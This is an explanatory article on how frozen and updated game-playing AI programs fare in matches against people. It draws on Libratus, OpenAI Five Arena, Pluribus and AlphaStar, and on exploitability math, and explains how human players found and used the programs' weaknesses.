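# Frozen and Updated AI Programs in Matches Against People

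## What can change between sessions of a match

Matches between people and game-playing programs have long served as public tests of artificial intelligence, in board games such as checkers, chess and Go and later in poker and professional video games. Some matches end within an afternoon, but others run for days or weeks, which gives the human side time to study the program. Players look for situations that it handles badly, share what they find and steer later games towards those situations. By the next session, the program may be unchanged, or its developers or its own software may have altered it overnight.

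In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands of poker over 20 days against Libratus, a program that Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown built at Carnegie Mellon University. After nine days, one of the professionals, Jimmy Chou, said that whenever they found a weakness it "disappears the next day", as Spice and Allen reported in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (2017). Software was changing Libratus overnight. The final margin, which *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* put at $1,766,250 in chips, combines hands from before and after those changes, so it does not measure the performance of a single version of the program.

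Suppose a player finds a way of betting that wins steadily on Monday, but the same bets lose on Tuesday. The player can't tell why from the final score alone. The program may have changed. It may also be the same program, and Monday's success may have been partly luck, either in the cards or because the program randomizes its moves. Or the player may have applied the idea less well on Tuesday.

### Terms

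A *policy* is the rule a program uses to choose its moves based on what it can observe. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function from everything observed so far to a probability for each possible action. The policy of OpenAI Five, the paper's program for playing the team video game Dota 2, was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a program's learned parameters saved at one moment of training.

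A *session* is a block of play, such as a day or a game, during which the program does not change. A *frozen program* keeps the same parameters, code and settings for the whole evaluation. An *updated program* changes between sessions of the same evaluation, whether people or its own software make the changes.

A *weakness* is a situation in which the program plays badly enough for an opponent to profit, and an *exploit* is a repeatable way of playing that takes advantage of it. A program can have a weakness for years without anyone finding an exploit for it. A *repair* is a change meant to remove a weakness, whether or not it succeeds. An exploit can also stop working without a repair. The *repair lag* is the time between the first use of an exploit and the repair made in response.

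### The parts that can change

A program's learned parameters are the most obvious thing that can change between sessions. Further training usually changes all of them at once, and a change that corrects play in one situation can disrupt it in others.

A program's code can change even when its neural network's parameters do not. In OpenAI Five, hand-written scripts decided the order in which characters bought items and controlled the team's courier. A developer could rewrite such a script overnight, and the program would play differently the next day with the same neural network.

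Many programs also store moves worked out in advance. Chess programs use an opening book, a table of prepared early moves. Libratus had a much larger equivalent, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The blueprint was a strategy computed before the match, detailed for the early betting and coarse for the rest. The nightly changes to Libratus were additions to this blueprint.

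Search settings govern how much a program calculates before it moves, and they can matter as much as training. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search. In chess, the network alone could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at its lowest level, but with search it beat Stockfish at level 5. An organiser who doubles the thinking time or assigns more computers therefore changes the opponent, even though its parameters stay the same. Spice and Allen mention that the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center increased the number of machines assigned to the Libratus match after it had begun.

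Finally, someone has to choose which checkpoint plays. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) took three checkpoints of their program AlphaStar from successive stages of training and tested them against people. All three were called AlphaStar, but the first and last were rated more than 2,000 points apart.

### A frozen program can still vary its play

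A frozen program can still vary its play. OpenAI Five drew each action at random from the probabilities its policy supplied, so the same position could lead to different moves. Its policy also took in the whole history of the game, so it could respond late in a game to what opponents had done early on. Libratus solved the later part of each hand while the hand was in progress, and varied the bet sizes it considered from one hand to the next so that opponents had to keep adjusting. A program could do all of these things while frozen throughout a match.

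A program is updated if it carries anything over from one session to the next, such as a record of an opponent's habits that it consults in later games, even if no developer has changed it. A program that starts every session in the same state is frozen, even if its play is inventive or varies in ways that an opponent could easily mistake for learning.

### Arrangements for a match

The table sets out five ways of running the machine's side, and what each implies for the player whose exploit has stopped working.

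| Arrangement | What differs from one session to the next | Why Monday's exploit may fail on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen checkpoint | Nothing in the program | Luck, random variation in its moves, or poorer execution by the player |
| A frozen pool, with a different agent drawn each game | Which saved agent plays | The new agent lacks the weakness; the exploit may work again when the old agent returns |
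| Automatic updates by a rule fixed in advance | Whatever the rule covers, such as entries in a precomputed strategy | The rule produced a repair, or altered something that the exploit relied on |
| Updates chosen by developers | Potentially anything: parameters, code, opening book, search settings | People studied the games and decided what to alter |
| Retraining between events | Parameters, and often the code and the version of the game | The opponent is a new program under an old name |

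A rule fixed in advance and a developer's judgement can produce the same repair on the same night. Another team can run the rule again on the same games to see what it would have done, but it can't rerun the decision the developer made that night.

Real projects also combine arrangements. Berner and colleagues modified OpenAI Five about once every two weeks over ten months, using a procedure they call surgery to carry the learned parameters over to a changed network or game. They moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before playing the world champions. OpenAI put the win rate of the version that played in its 2019 Finals at 99.9% against the version that had played earlier at The International, the game's annual championship. A team that lost to the earlier version and returned with a plan to beat it would have faced a much stronger program than the one it had prepared for.

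### Best response and exploitability

In two-player zero-sum games, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, "how weak is this program?" has a precise answer. Every such game, if finite, has a value *v*: the average payoff that a player can guarantee by optimal play, whatever the opponent does. The *best response* to a given, fixed strategy is the strategy that scores highest against it. *Exploitability* is how much more a strategy loses to its best response than an optimal strategy would lose:

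$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{b}\, u(\pi, b)$$

Here π is the program's strategy, *b* ranges over every strategy open to the opponent, and *u*(π, *b*) is the program's average payoff. The formula takes the minimum because the opponent's best result is the program's worst. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the quantity this way for a single strategy. Timbers and colleagues and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) average it over the two sides of the game, so figures from different papers can be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses.

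Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the game's value is 0 because the game is symmetric. Suppose a program throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round. Always throwing rock gains 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and always throwing scissors gains 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. Paper is therefore the best response. The program's payoff against it is −1/4, so its exploitability, the game's value minus that payoff, is 0 − (−1/4) = 1/4.

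Against an opponent who throws scissors with frequency *s* and paper with frequency *p*, the program wins (*s* − *p*)/4 per round on average, so it comes out ahead of anyone who prefers scissors to paper. It could beat a thousand such people, each over a long enough series, because none of them threw enough paper, and it would remain exactly as exploitable as before. By contrast, a program that throws each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero but never beats anyone on average. As Timbers and colleagues note, it only ties with an opponent who always throws rock.

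Poker programs show the same gap on a large scale. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) examined entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Poker researchers measure results in mbb/game, thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) won per hand. The three leading programs of 2016 finished within 24 mbb/game of one another in their direct matches. Lisý and Bowling then built an attacker with access to each program's strategy. It inferred from the program's actions how likely each hidden hand was, and chose its own action by looking one step ahead. Because the attacker plays legal poker, it cannot win more than a best response would, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. They ran it against the second- and third-placed programs of 2016 and two older entrants. All four were exploitable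 for more than 3,180 mbb/game, while a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game. Act1, the least exploitable of the four, had lost its direct match to Slumbot, which was also one of the four.

A failed attack on a program proves much less than a successful one. Lisý and Bowling tested the same attacker against another program, which distinguished every hand but considered few bet sizes. Restricted to those sizes, the attacker lost 536 mbb/game, although a full best response under the same restriction would have won 90. With more bet sizes available, the attacker won 2,403. Likewise, people who study a program and find no weakness may have met a sound opponent, or they may have searched in the wrong place.

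Exact exploitability figures are rarely available for the games people care about. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that exploitability requires a best response, which can be hard to compute, and the no-limit poker of these competitions has around 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues approximate the best response by training a second program against the first. This works because the learner can treat an opponent that never changes as part of the environment. Their attacker found a highly effective exploit in Go against their version of AlphaZero, whose network had won every game against two established Go programs. The exploit depended on how the computer scored the final board, and the researchers say that human players would have counted the position as a win for AlphaZero. Giving AlphaZero more search did not remove the weakness, but it made the exploit take significantly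 longer to find.

That last result matters for matches with people because an exploitability score can be too coarse. In a game without chance or hidden information, one reliable winning line against a fixed program makes it as exploitable as a program that always resigns. For such games, Timbers and colleagues suggest asking how hard the exploit is to learn.

Exploitability is a property of a fixed strategy. A frozen pool of agents also has an exploitability, provided that the rule for drawing agents is fixed too. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always throws rock, one that always throws paper and one that always throws scissors each have an exploitability of 1. If one of the three is drawn at random before every round and the opponent is not told which, the pool has an exploitability of zero. In longer games, this protection shrinks as opponents learn to recognise an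 agent from its opening moves.

Each version of an updated program has its own exploitability. For example, if players spend Monday throwing paper against the program that favours rock, it might shift overnight to throwing scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. On Tuesday, paper would lose 1/4 per round, but rock would win 1/4 per round, so the program's exploitability would be unchanged. If the program had instead shifted to equal thirds, paper would break even and the exploitability would fall to zero. Players who tried only paper on Tuesday would learn that the old exploit had stopped working, but not whether another had opened.

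In the same example, if players switch to rock on Wednesday but the program has moved to favouring paper, they lose again. A program that rotates in this way beats anyone who prepares each day for the previous day's version, even though every version is as exploitable as the first. Its success depends on the repair lag, because a player who finds the new weakness in the morning can exploit it all afternoon.

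### Four claims a match might support

People cite matches in support of at least four different claims.

1. *This version beat these people.* The claim concerns one program, named opponents and the conditions of play. It needs enough games to make luck an unlikely explanation.

2. *This version withstands determined study.* Here opponents must be able to return to the same version, knowing what they face and having reason to attack it. AlphaStar played anonymously on a public ladder, and Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions do not directly measure how well it would stand up to exploitation under repeated play. OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena, to find out whether creative play could beat it consistently.

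3. *This updating process keeps ahead of these people.* The contestant is now the program together with whatever changes it: the overnight rule or the developers, the computers at their disposal and the hours between sessions. Libratus competed in this form. The claim can be true when the second is false for every version that played, as the rotating rock-paper-scissors program shows.

4. *The advantage will last.* This is a forecast. It covers opponents who have not yet played, methods they may pass on to one another, and, for an updated program, repairs that somebody must go on making after the match is over.

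## Frozen programs open to repeated attack, including OpenAI Five Arena

A frozen program gives its human opponents their best chance of winning, because whatever they learn about it in one game still holds in the next. Any weakness they find remains for the rest of the event.

### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five for about 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on 18 April 2019 until just before midnight on 21 April. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) explained that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program, and that it did not know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five. Visitors could also play alongside the program in a cooperative mode, but only the competitive games matter here.

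In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a structure in the enemy base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base along three lanes that cross the map. Each player controls one hero, a character chosen before the game starts. The full game had 117 heroes at the time, but OpenAI Five could play only 17, so Arena games used only those.

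The smaller pool of heroes limited what the human side could try. In a discussion thread that the pseudonymous writer gwern started shortly before the Arena opened, one commenter said the usual answer to the program's early group attacks was split-pushing, in which fast-moving heroes avoid the enemy group and attack undefended buildings elsewhere. The heroes best suited to this, the commenter said, were not among the 17 available. Another commenter thought professional teams had little reason to practise the reduced game, because the tournaments that paid them used the full one.

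### Was the program frozen?

While the Arena was open, a player asked OpenAI's staff on Reddit how often the program would update over the weekend. Team member nadipity posted a reply from a colleague, David Farhi, who said that the program was not updating from the Arena games at all and that the team had exported a "frozen model" from its training system a few days earlier. The program had kept training against itself since then. Farhi said the team "probably" wouldn't switch to a newer copy, because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk.

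That "probably" leaves slight doubt, since Farhi was describing a plan for a weekend that had not finished. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, published after the event, reported that learning was turned off and that everyone played the same version. It is therefore reasonable to treat the Arena as a test of a frozen program.

It's less clear whether this was the same version that beat OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) describes it as the same version. Farhi's answer fits either that version or a slightly later checkpoint from the same training run. After ten months of training, a few extra days would probably have made little difference to its strength.

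Valve, which publishes Dota 2, could also have disrupted the test by releasing a new version of the game. The frozen program would then have been playing a game slightly different from the one it had learned. Each new version required further training, and nadipity wrote that the team was hoping Valve would not release one before the Arena closed.

### Counting the games

People formed 3,193 teams and played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Berner and colleagues report a win rate of 99.4%, but they add in a footnote that people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Players often quit when they were losing, and some left as soon as hero selection went against them, before the game began. OpenAI Five never quit, so the researchers counted every abandoned game as a win for it, though they note that a small number probably ended for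 technical or personal reasons.

That leaves 4,075 wins in games that the human side saw through to the end. The human win rate is therefore either

$$\frac{42}{7{,}257} \approx 0.6\% \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{42}{4{,}075 + 42} \approx 1.0\%,$$

depending on whether the abandoned games count. The lower figure assumes that people would have lost every game they left. The higher one ignores those games altogether, which flatters the human side, because most of the people who left were probably losing. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combined the two counts by pairing the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate. Over completed games, the program's win rate was 99.0%.

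Neither calculation accounts for rehearsal. A team testing an opening against an unchanging opponent has good reason to quit and start again as soon as the opening fails. Each restart would count as a loss, even if it helped the team win later.

Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat OpenAI Five in the Arena, after 459 games and six hours and nine minutes. The team won in about 45 minutes, with 34 kills to 24. By the thousandth game, three teams had beaten the program, according to WIN.gg. When Vice's *We Will Win* appeared, the program had won 1,923 games and lost 9, although one of the losses was still under investigation because the leaderboard credited the win to a single player after seven minutes.

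Subtracting that score from the final one gives 33 human wins in the remaining 5,325 games, or 0.6%, compared with 0.5% up to that point. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The comparison is also a poor measure of learning, because the later games include both people who had studied the program for days and people who had just arrived.

### How people won

Players shared their findings on Reddit and Discord. Niklas Högström, a Swedish player known as Wagamama, encouraged the others by pointing out that the bots were locked: "They are not learning, but we humans are." Players concluded from his team's game that the program never tried to deny towers (destroy its own failing towers before the enemy could). They also found that it coped badly with split-pushing.

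Players also learned about the program's weaknesses from the Reddit session with OpenAI's staff. One commenter explained that the program could not see where Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, had landed. Its heroes would walk into the area and leave only once they had taken damage. A member of the OpenAI team agreed that the engineers had left some observations out. Staff also listed parts of the game that the program had learned less well than they expected, such as placing wards, which reveal parts of the map.

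One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. According to ONE Esports, the players split-pushed, avoided full-team fights, and killed the program's creeps before they could reach the players' base. Heroes in Dota 2 do much less damage to buildings when they attack without creeps, so this kept the base safe even when the players were away. The players also used invisibility, which the program handled poorly, to attack buildings and then escape. The program was slow to defend its Ancient once it was exposed, and the players had bought items for destroying buildings quickly.

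Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, similarly told Vice that people were winning by using every weakness they could find, building up resources gradually and never taking a fair fight. Some of the weaknesses came from parts of the program that followed hand-written scripts. In a tweet quoted by ONE Esports, Brockman pointed out that more training would not change these, but that the program could still learn to deal with invisibility.

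Luck can't explain ten wins in a row. If the team had a 1% chance of winning each game, its chance of winning any particular ten would have been 1 in 10^20. Even a team that won half its games would win all of a given ten only about once in a thousand tries. The streak exaggerates the team's overall success, because it leaves out any games the players lost while working out their method. But by the time of the streak, their chance of winning a game was clearly far above the overall rate of 0.6% or 1.0%.

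Accounts of the shorter streaks conflict. Engadget counted three other teams that won three games in a row. Those teams and the ten-win team would account for 19 of the 42 wins, leaving 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams, which is impossible. WIN.gg counted two teams with streaks between three and ten games, which fits OpenAI's totals.

### What the overall win rate leaves out

The Arena's win rate mostly reflects play against people who barely knew the program. The 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, an average of 2.3 each, so most teams can't have had much chance to try an idea, see how it failed and come back with a better one.

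An invented example shows how misleading such an average can be. Suppose 3,000 teams play two games each and lose them all, while ten other teams study the program closely, play ten games each and win half. People would win 50 of the 6,100 games, or 0.8%. That is close to the rate in the Arena, even though the practised teams in the example are an even match for the program.

GamesBeat reported that teams with at least one victory won 24% of their games, which comes closer to showing what a practised team could do. If that is a pooled rate, the 29 winning teams played about 175 games, or six each, well above the average for all teams. Still, the figure can't be used as the win rate of experienced teams, because it leaves out every team that practised for hours and never won, and includes any team that won its only game.

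Answering the question would require knowing how often teams won their first game against the program, their second, their tenth and so on. The calculation would have to follow the same people across games, because those who keep playing may have been stronger from the start. The date of each game would also matter, because a team playing its first game on Sunday could have read what others had learned since Thursday.

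Tracking teams alone would not show how much experience their players had against the program. GamesBeat reported that 115 players beat it in competitive mode, but 29 winning teams of five would have 145 places. Unless some of those teams were short of players, some people must have won with more than one team. A team's first game could therefore include a player with many earlier attempts.

Before the results were in, Brockman raised with Vice the questions of whether top teams could learn to beat the program consistently and whether people could find exploits that would let even low-ranked teams win. The ten-win streak suggests that at least one team could beat it consistently. The record contains no sign of an exploit that an average team could learn and use. The 115 winning players had an average rating of 6,500, and 63% of them held the game's top rank, Immortal.

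After the event, Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kinds of easy exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from. The winners' ratings support him, since the repeatable way to win that people did find took coordination and a high level of skill. He went further, saying the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert. But one team had used a set of known weaknesses to win ten games in a row within 78 hours, and the event ended before others had much time to copy the method. OpenAI then retired the program from competition, so nobody found out whether lower-ranked teams could have learned it.

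### Pluribus and the poker professionals

The Arena gave many players a little time each, while Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, gave a few players much more time against Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They recruited 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million at the game. On each day of play, five of the professionals played against one copy of Pluribus, until the group had completed 10,000 hands. One of the 13, Jimmy Chou, had played against Libratus two years earlier.

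Brown and Sandholm used aliases to hide the professionals' identities from one another but did not disguise Pluribus, so the professionals knew which player was the machine. With five human seats in each hand, the 13 professionals averaged about 3,850 hands each. At the reported pace of 180 hands an hour, they played for a little over 20 hours each, far longer than a typical Arena team.

In other respects, the professionals had less opportunity to study the program. Brown and Sandholm asked them not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was running, so they could not pool what they learned as people did around the Arena. They could not use software to help with strategy during play, and they learned their luck-adjusted results only after the experiment. They were paid between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on how well they did against the whole table, so they could try to earn more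 by looking for mistakes by the other four people as well as by Pluribus. The program also played little part in most of their hands.

Pluribus won an average of 47.7 mbb/game after the researchers reduced the effect of luck with AIVAT, a method that corrects for the cards dealt and the program's own random choices. The standard error, which measures how far the remaining luck would typically shift that average, was 25.0 mbb/game. On the researchers' test, a break-even program would have done this well less than 3% of the time.

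Like Libratus, Pluribus combined a blueprint computed before the match with search during each hand, which a frozen program can also do. In a separate experiment with two other professionals, the researchers promised that Pluribus would not change its strategy based on how long the players took to decide. This ruled out one way Pluribus might have adapted to its opponents, but it was a narrower promise than keeping the program frozen.

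The match was too short to show clearly whether the professionals improved. Brown and Sandholm treated all hands as independent samples from the same distribution, while acknowledging that people may adjust their strategy as they play. If we split the match into two halves of 5,000 hands, the standard error of each half rises to about 35 mbb/game, and that of the difference between them is about 50. The professionals would have had to improve by roughly 100 mbb/game from the first half to the second for the change to be distinguishable from luck. That is twice Pluribus's margin of victory, so they could have gone from losing heavily to breaking even without the results establishing it.

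In the separate experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, at home and on their own schedule. Because all their opponents used the same strategy, they had a better chance to observe it. Ferguson lost an average of 25.2 mbb/game and Elias 40.2. Their combined losses were too large for luck to be a likely explanation, but the averages again cover all the hands, so they don't show whether either player did better with practice.

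### Testers in Capture the Flag and a champion in Stratego

DeepMind searched more directly for ways to exploit agents in a video game. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Max Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Besides holding a tournament with human players, they had two professional games testers play repeatedly against one fixed pair of agents. The testers, who could talk to each other freely, won 25% of their games and drew 6.3% after 12 hours of practice.

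Unlike the Arena's totals, this result gives a win rate for known people after a known amount of practice. After 12 hours, the two testers were winning a quarter of their games, but the agents still won more than two-thirds, so the testers had not found a dependable exploit. A larger group that shared its findings could have tried more ideas and might have done better in the same number of hours.

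A much smaller test used Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges an army of pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent, who must work them out during play. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented Ataraxos, a program that learned by playing against itself and searched during games. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players in the world, and won 15, drew four and lost one.

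That score is strong evidence that Ataraxos was the better player in those games, but much weaker evidence of how it would fare against someone who had studied it. If Niemeijer had needed ten games to notice a weakness, he would have had only ten left to exploit it.

### How much a failed search proves

If OpenAI had closed the Arena after six hours, its program would have been unbeaten in more than 450 games. A standard statistical calculation would have put the human chance of winning at no more than about 0.7% per game, with 95% confidence. That estimate would have been fair for more teams like those that had already played, but badly wrong for the team that later won ten games in a row. That team almost certainly played against the same set of parameters, so the weaknesses it used had been there since the first game.

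How much an unbeaten record shows therefore depends on how thoroughly people searched for weaknesses. Exploits can take many failed attempts to develop, and Arena players had only one weekend. GamesBeat reported that players spent an average of two and a half hours with the program across both modes, and that one person spent nearly 30 hours.

Access also matters, because a program that has withstood people playing over the internet may still lose to someone who has a copy of it. Arena players could watch what the program did, but they couldn't inspect its parameters or run their own copy to replay a difficult position repeatedly. Researchers who could train attackers against fixed copies of strong Go programs found exploits that ordinary opponents had not found.

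Skill is harder to judge, because experts in a game are not always experts in attacking a particular program. The professionals who faced Pluribus knew poker extremely well, but they also had to beat each other. The testers in Capture the Flag had a narrower task and could focus on it entirely. In the Arena, strong players had to adapt to a smaller set of heroes that they had no other reason to practise.

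When one team repeatedly beats a frozen program, others can try the same method against the saved checkpoint and measure how much practice the method takes.

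## Frozen checkpoints under hidden identity: AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

People can exploit what they learn about a frozen program only if they know when they are facing it and can face it again. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built AlphaStar, tested it against people in two settings where at least one of these conditions was missing. In December 2018, two professionals knew they were playing a machine but met a different version of it in each game. In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on the public StarCraft II ladder, so people did not know which of their opponents was the machine.

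Vinyals and colleagues write that they chose the ladder's conditions to estimate AlphaStar's strength in an "approximately stationary" setting, where opponents play in much the same way from one game to the next. The ladder ratings therefore measure how AlphaStar did against people who were not trying to beat it in particular. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings don't directly measure how it would do against people who were.

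### A different agent for every game

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a "league", a population of agents that play against one another. The first agents learned by imitating human games. New agents then branched off from existing ones and kept learning, while frozen copies of the older agents stayed in the league as opponents.

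DeepMind held the matches in private in December 2018 and announced them in January 2019. Dario Wünsch (TLO), a professional player, lost 5–0. He specialised in Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race that AlphaStar could then play. A week later his team-mate Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the strongest Protoss players in the world, also lost 5–0.

According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind drew the agents for these matches "without replacement" from the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit, so each game had a different agent. Korzekwa (2019) also counted 11 agents in 11 games, including a later live game against MaNa, in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

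Each professional saw five strategies once each, which gave him little chance of working out a best response to any of them. One agent built large numbers of Disruptors, a unit with a powerful explosive shot, while others relied on Stalkers that could teleport short distances. A player who lost to the Disruptors and worked out an answer overnight could not try it the next day, because he would face a different agent that might not build any.

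Advice from TLO would not have helped MaNa much either, because DeepMind trained its agents for another week between the two matches. Korzekwa calculates from DeepMind's published chart that the agents that played MaNa won 94% of their training games against the agents that played TLO.

The five agents shared a training process, so they could have shared weaknesses, and a player might have noticed one. But he would have had to tell a shared weakness from the habits of individual agents after seeing each agent only once.

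A commenter on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) asked why DeepMind had not let the same agent play more than one game, to see whether it learned from its mistakes. A frozen agent would not have learned between games, although its human opponent could have learned from the agent's mistakes.

### MaNa's win in the live game

MaNa played once more on 24 January 2019, during the broadcast in which DeepMind announced the results, and beat a new agent. The first ten agents could view the whole visible map at once, but this one had to move a camera around it as people do. DeepMind had trained the new agent for only seven days.

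MaNa scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals, which are strong against the Stalkers the agent was massing. He also threatened the agent's base with a Warp Prism, a flying transport that can drop units and pick them up. The agent moved its whole army back and forth after the transport instead of leaving a small group at home to deal with it. One commenter who watched the replay thought the agent had been winning until then.

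Korzekwa considers three explanations for the defeat: the agent may have coped badly with the camera, it may have needed more training, or all 11 agents may have had obvious flaws that MaNa only learned to use in his sixth game. He thinks the camera and the short training are more likely causes, but he can't rule out shared flaws, because nobody outside DeepMind knew whether the December agents had met this kind of harassment in training. The new agent's high rating on DeepMind's internal leaderboard doesn't show which explanation is right, because it came from games against other agents, which may never have tried what MaNa did.

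One win isn't enough to tell whether MaNa had found an exploit. Another commenter was ready to bet that he would win a rematch 5–0. DeepMind could have tested this by letting him play the same agent again. It could also have tested Korzekwa's last explanation by letting him try the Warp Prism against the five agents that had beaten him in December. The published results include no such games.

### How the ladder test worked

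StarCraft II's online service, Battle.net, pairs players who have similar Match Making Ratings (MMR), which go up after a win and down after a loss. In July 2019 the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that experimental versions of AlphaStar would soon play a small number of games on the European ladder.

Players could agree to take part by clicking a button in the game, and most did. Battle.net could then match those who opted in with AlphaStar as it would with any other opponent, and the result would change their rating as usual. Blizzard Entertainment did not reveal when or how often the program would play. Its account names did not identify it as a program, since people on the ladder often play under anonymous names too. AlphaStar received no information about its opponents' identities, so it could not prepare for particular people.

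Blizzard also told players that AlphaStar would not learn from its ladder games. DeepMind trained it only on recordings of human games and on games between agents. Each version was therefore frozen while it was on the ladder. When Blizzard changed the map selection a few weeks before the test, the researchers restricted AlphaStar to the four maps that remained from the earlier selection rather than retraining it.

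DeepMind had one agent for each race and tested each at three checkpoints, which makes nine frozen programs in all.

| Checkpoint | Training | Games per race | Starting rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games only | 30 | None (new accounts) | Average rating 3,699, above 84% of ranked players |
| Middle | 27 days in the league | 60 | None (new accounts) | Within the top 0.5% |
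| Final | 44 days in the league | 30 | Drawn from the middle agents' ratings | Protoss 6,275; Terran 6,048; Zerg 5,835 |

On average, the final agents were rated higher than 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. All three reached Grandmaster level, the league for the top 200 players in each region.

The blind design gave people little opportunity to study any of the nine programs, so training is by far the most likely reason for the rise of more than 2,000 points from the supervised agents to the final ones.

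### The case for hiding the machine

DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did against people using their usual mix of strategies. If opponents had known they were playing AlphaStar, some would have tried tricks they would never use against a person, and others would have played more cautiously than usual. Later opponents would also have had an advantage over earlier ones as word spread about what worked. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, David Silver, one of AlphaStar's leaders, described DeepMind's question as "how well does this pool of humans perform against us?"

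Ordinary conditions also make the program's rating comparable to everyone else's. People on the ladder earn their ratings mostly against strangers who have not prepared for them. If the program's fame led every opponent to prepare for it, it might end up with a lower rating than an equally strong person.

The researchers calculated AlphaStar's rating by treating its results as independent draws from the same distribution. Hiding the program's identity also makes this assumption more plausible, since it fails if opponents improve against the program during the test.

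### The case against

Two programs with very different weaknesses can get the same score in a blind test. Suppose program A wins 60% of its games whatever its opponents do. Program B wins 65% of ordinary games but always loses to one trick, which 8% of people happen to use. In blind play, B wins 0.92 × 65%, or about 60%, of its games. If both programs then play openly for a month and everyone learns the trick, A will still win 60% of its games and B will win none.

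In 30 blind games, B would lose to the trick two or three times. Those losses would look much like its others, and the winners would not know they had found a weakness. Even if they did, they could not ask for a rematch. In OpenAI Five Arena, by contrast, people knew they were playing against a program and could play it as often as they liked.

AlphaStar probably had weaknesses. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. In DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. The ladder test could not show how much a player like MaNa would gain from ten games against the same agent.

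An organiser could in principle combine concealment with repeated play by letting people play many games against a mix of old and new versions without saying which was which. The old versions would serve as a control.

### The middle agents lose their disguise

Vinyals and colleagues report that the middle agents played 60 games for each race but lost their anonymity after 50, and press accounts repeat the lower number. The figures can both be right if players recognised the accounts after 50 games and DeepMind stopped after 60. The researchers' total of 360 games supports this reading, because it is the sum of 30, 60 and 30 games for each of the three races. Some players therefore probably knew which accounts to look for during the last ten games for each race.

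Players were able to identify AlphaStar accounts partly from their game counts. They noticed three accounts that had completed exactly the same number of games over a similar period, then found actions in the replays that would be very hard for a person to perform. For the final agents, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly.

Individual games also contained clues. Korzekwa describes a match in which the Dutch player Lowko beat an opponent who never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts strong players use to select sets of units. By September 2019, other people had posted dozens of replays of opponents who didn't use them either. The suspected AlphaStar accounts sometimes trapped units behind their own buildings, crowded an army into a dangerous bottleneck, or persisted with a failing plan.

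By then people were pooling what they knew about AlphaStar, much as they had around the Arena. But Korzekwa found it unclear whether anyone had recognised it during a game, when that knowledge would have been useful. The replays also came from an unknown mixture of versions, so someone who saw an agent trap its own units could not tell whether it was the supervised, middle or final checkpoint, or whether the fault still existed.

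The leak probably had little effect on the middle agents' ratings, which were still rising when DeepMind stopped the test. But a rating that is still rising has not yet caught up with the player's strength, so the middle agents were probably better than their ratings suggested. The improvement from the middle agents to the final ones may therefore be smaller than the difference in their ratings.

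### A rating carried over from an older version

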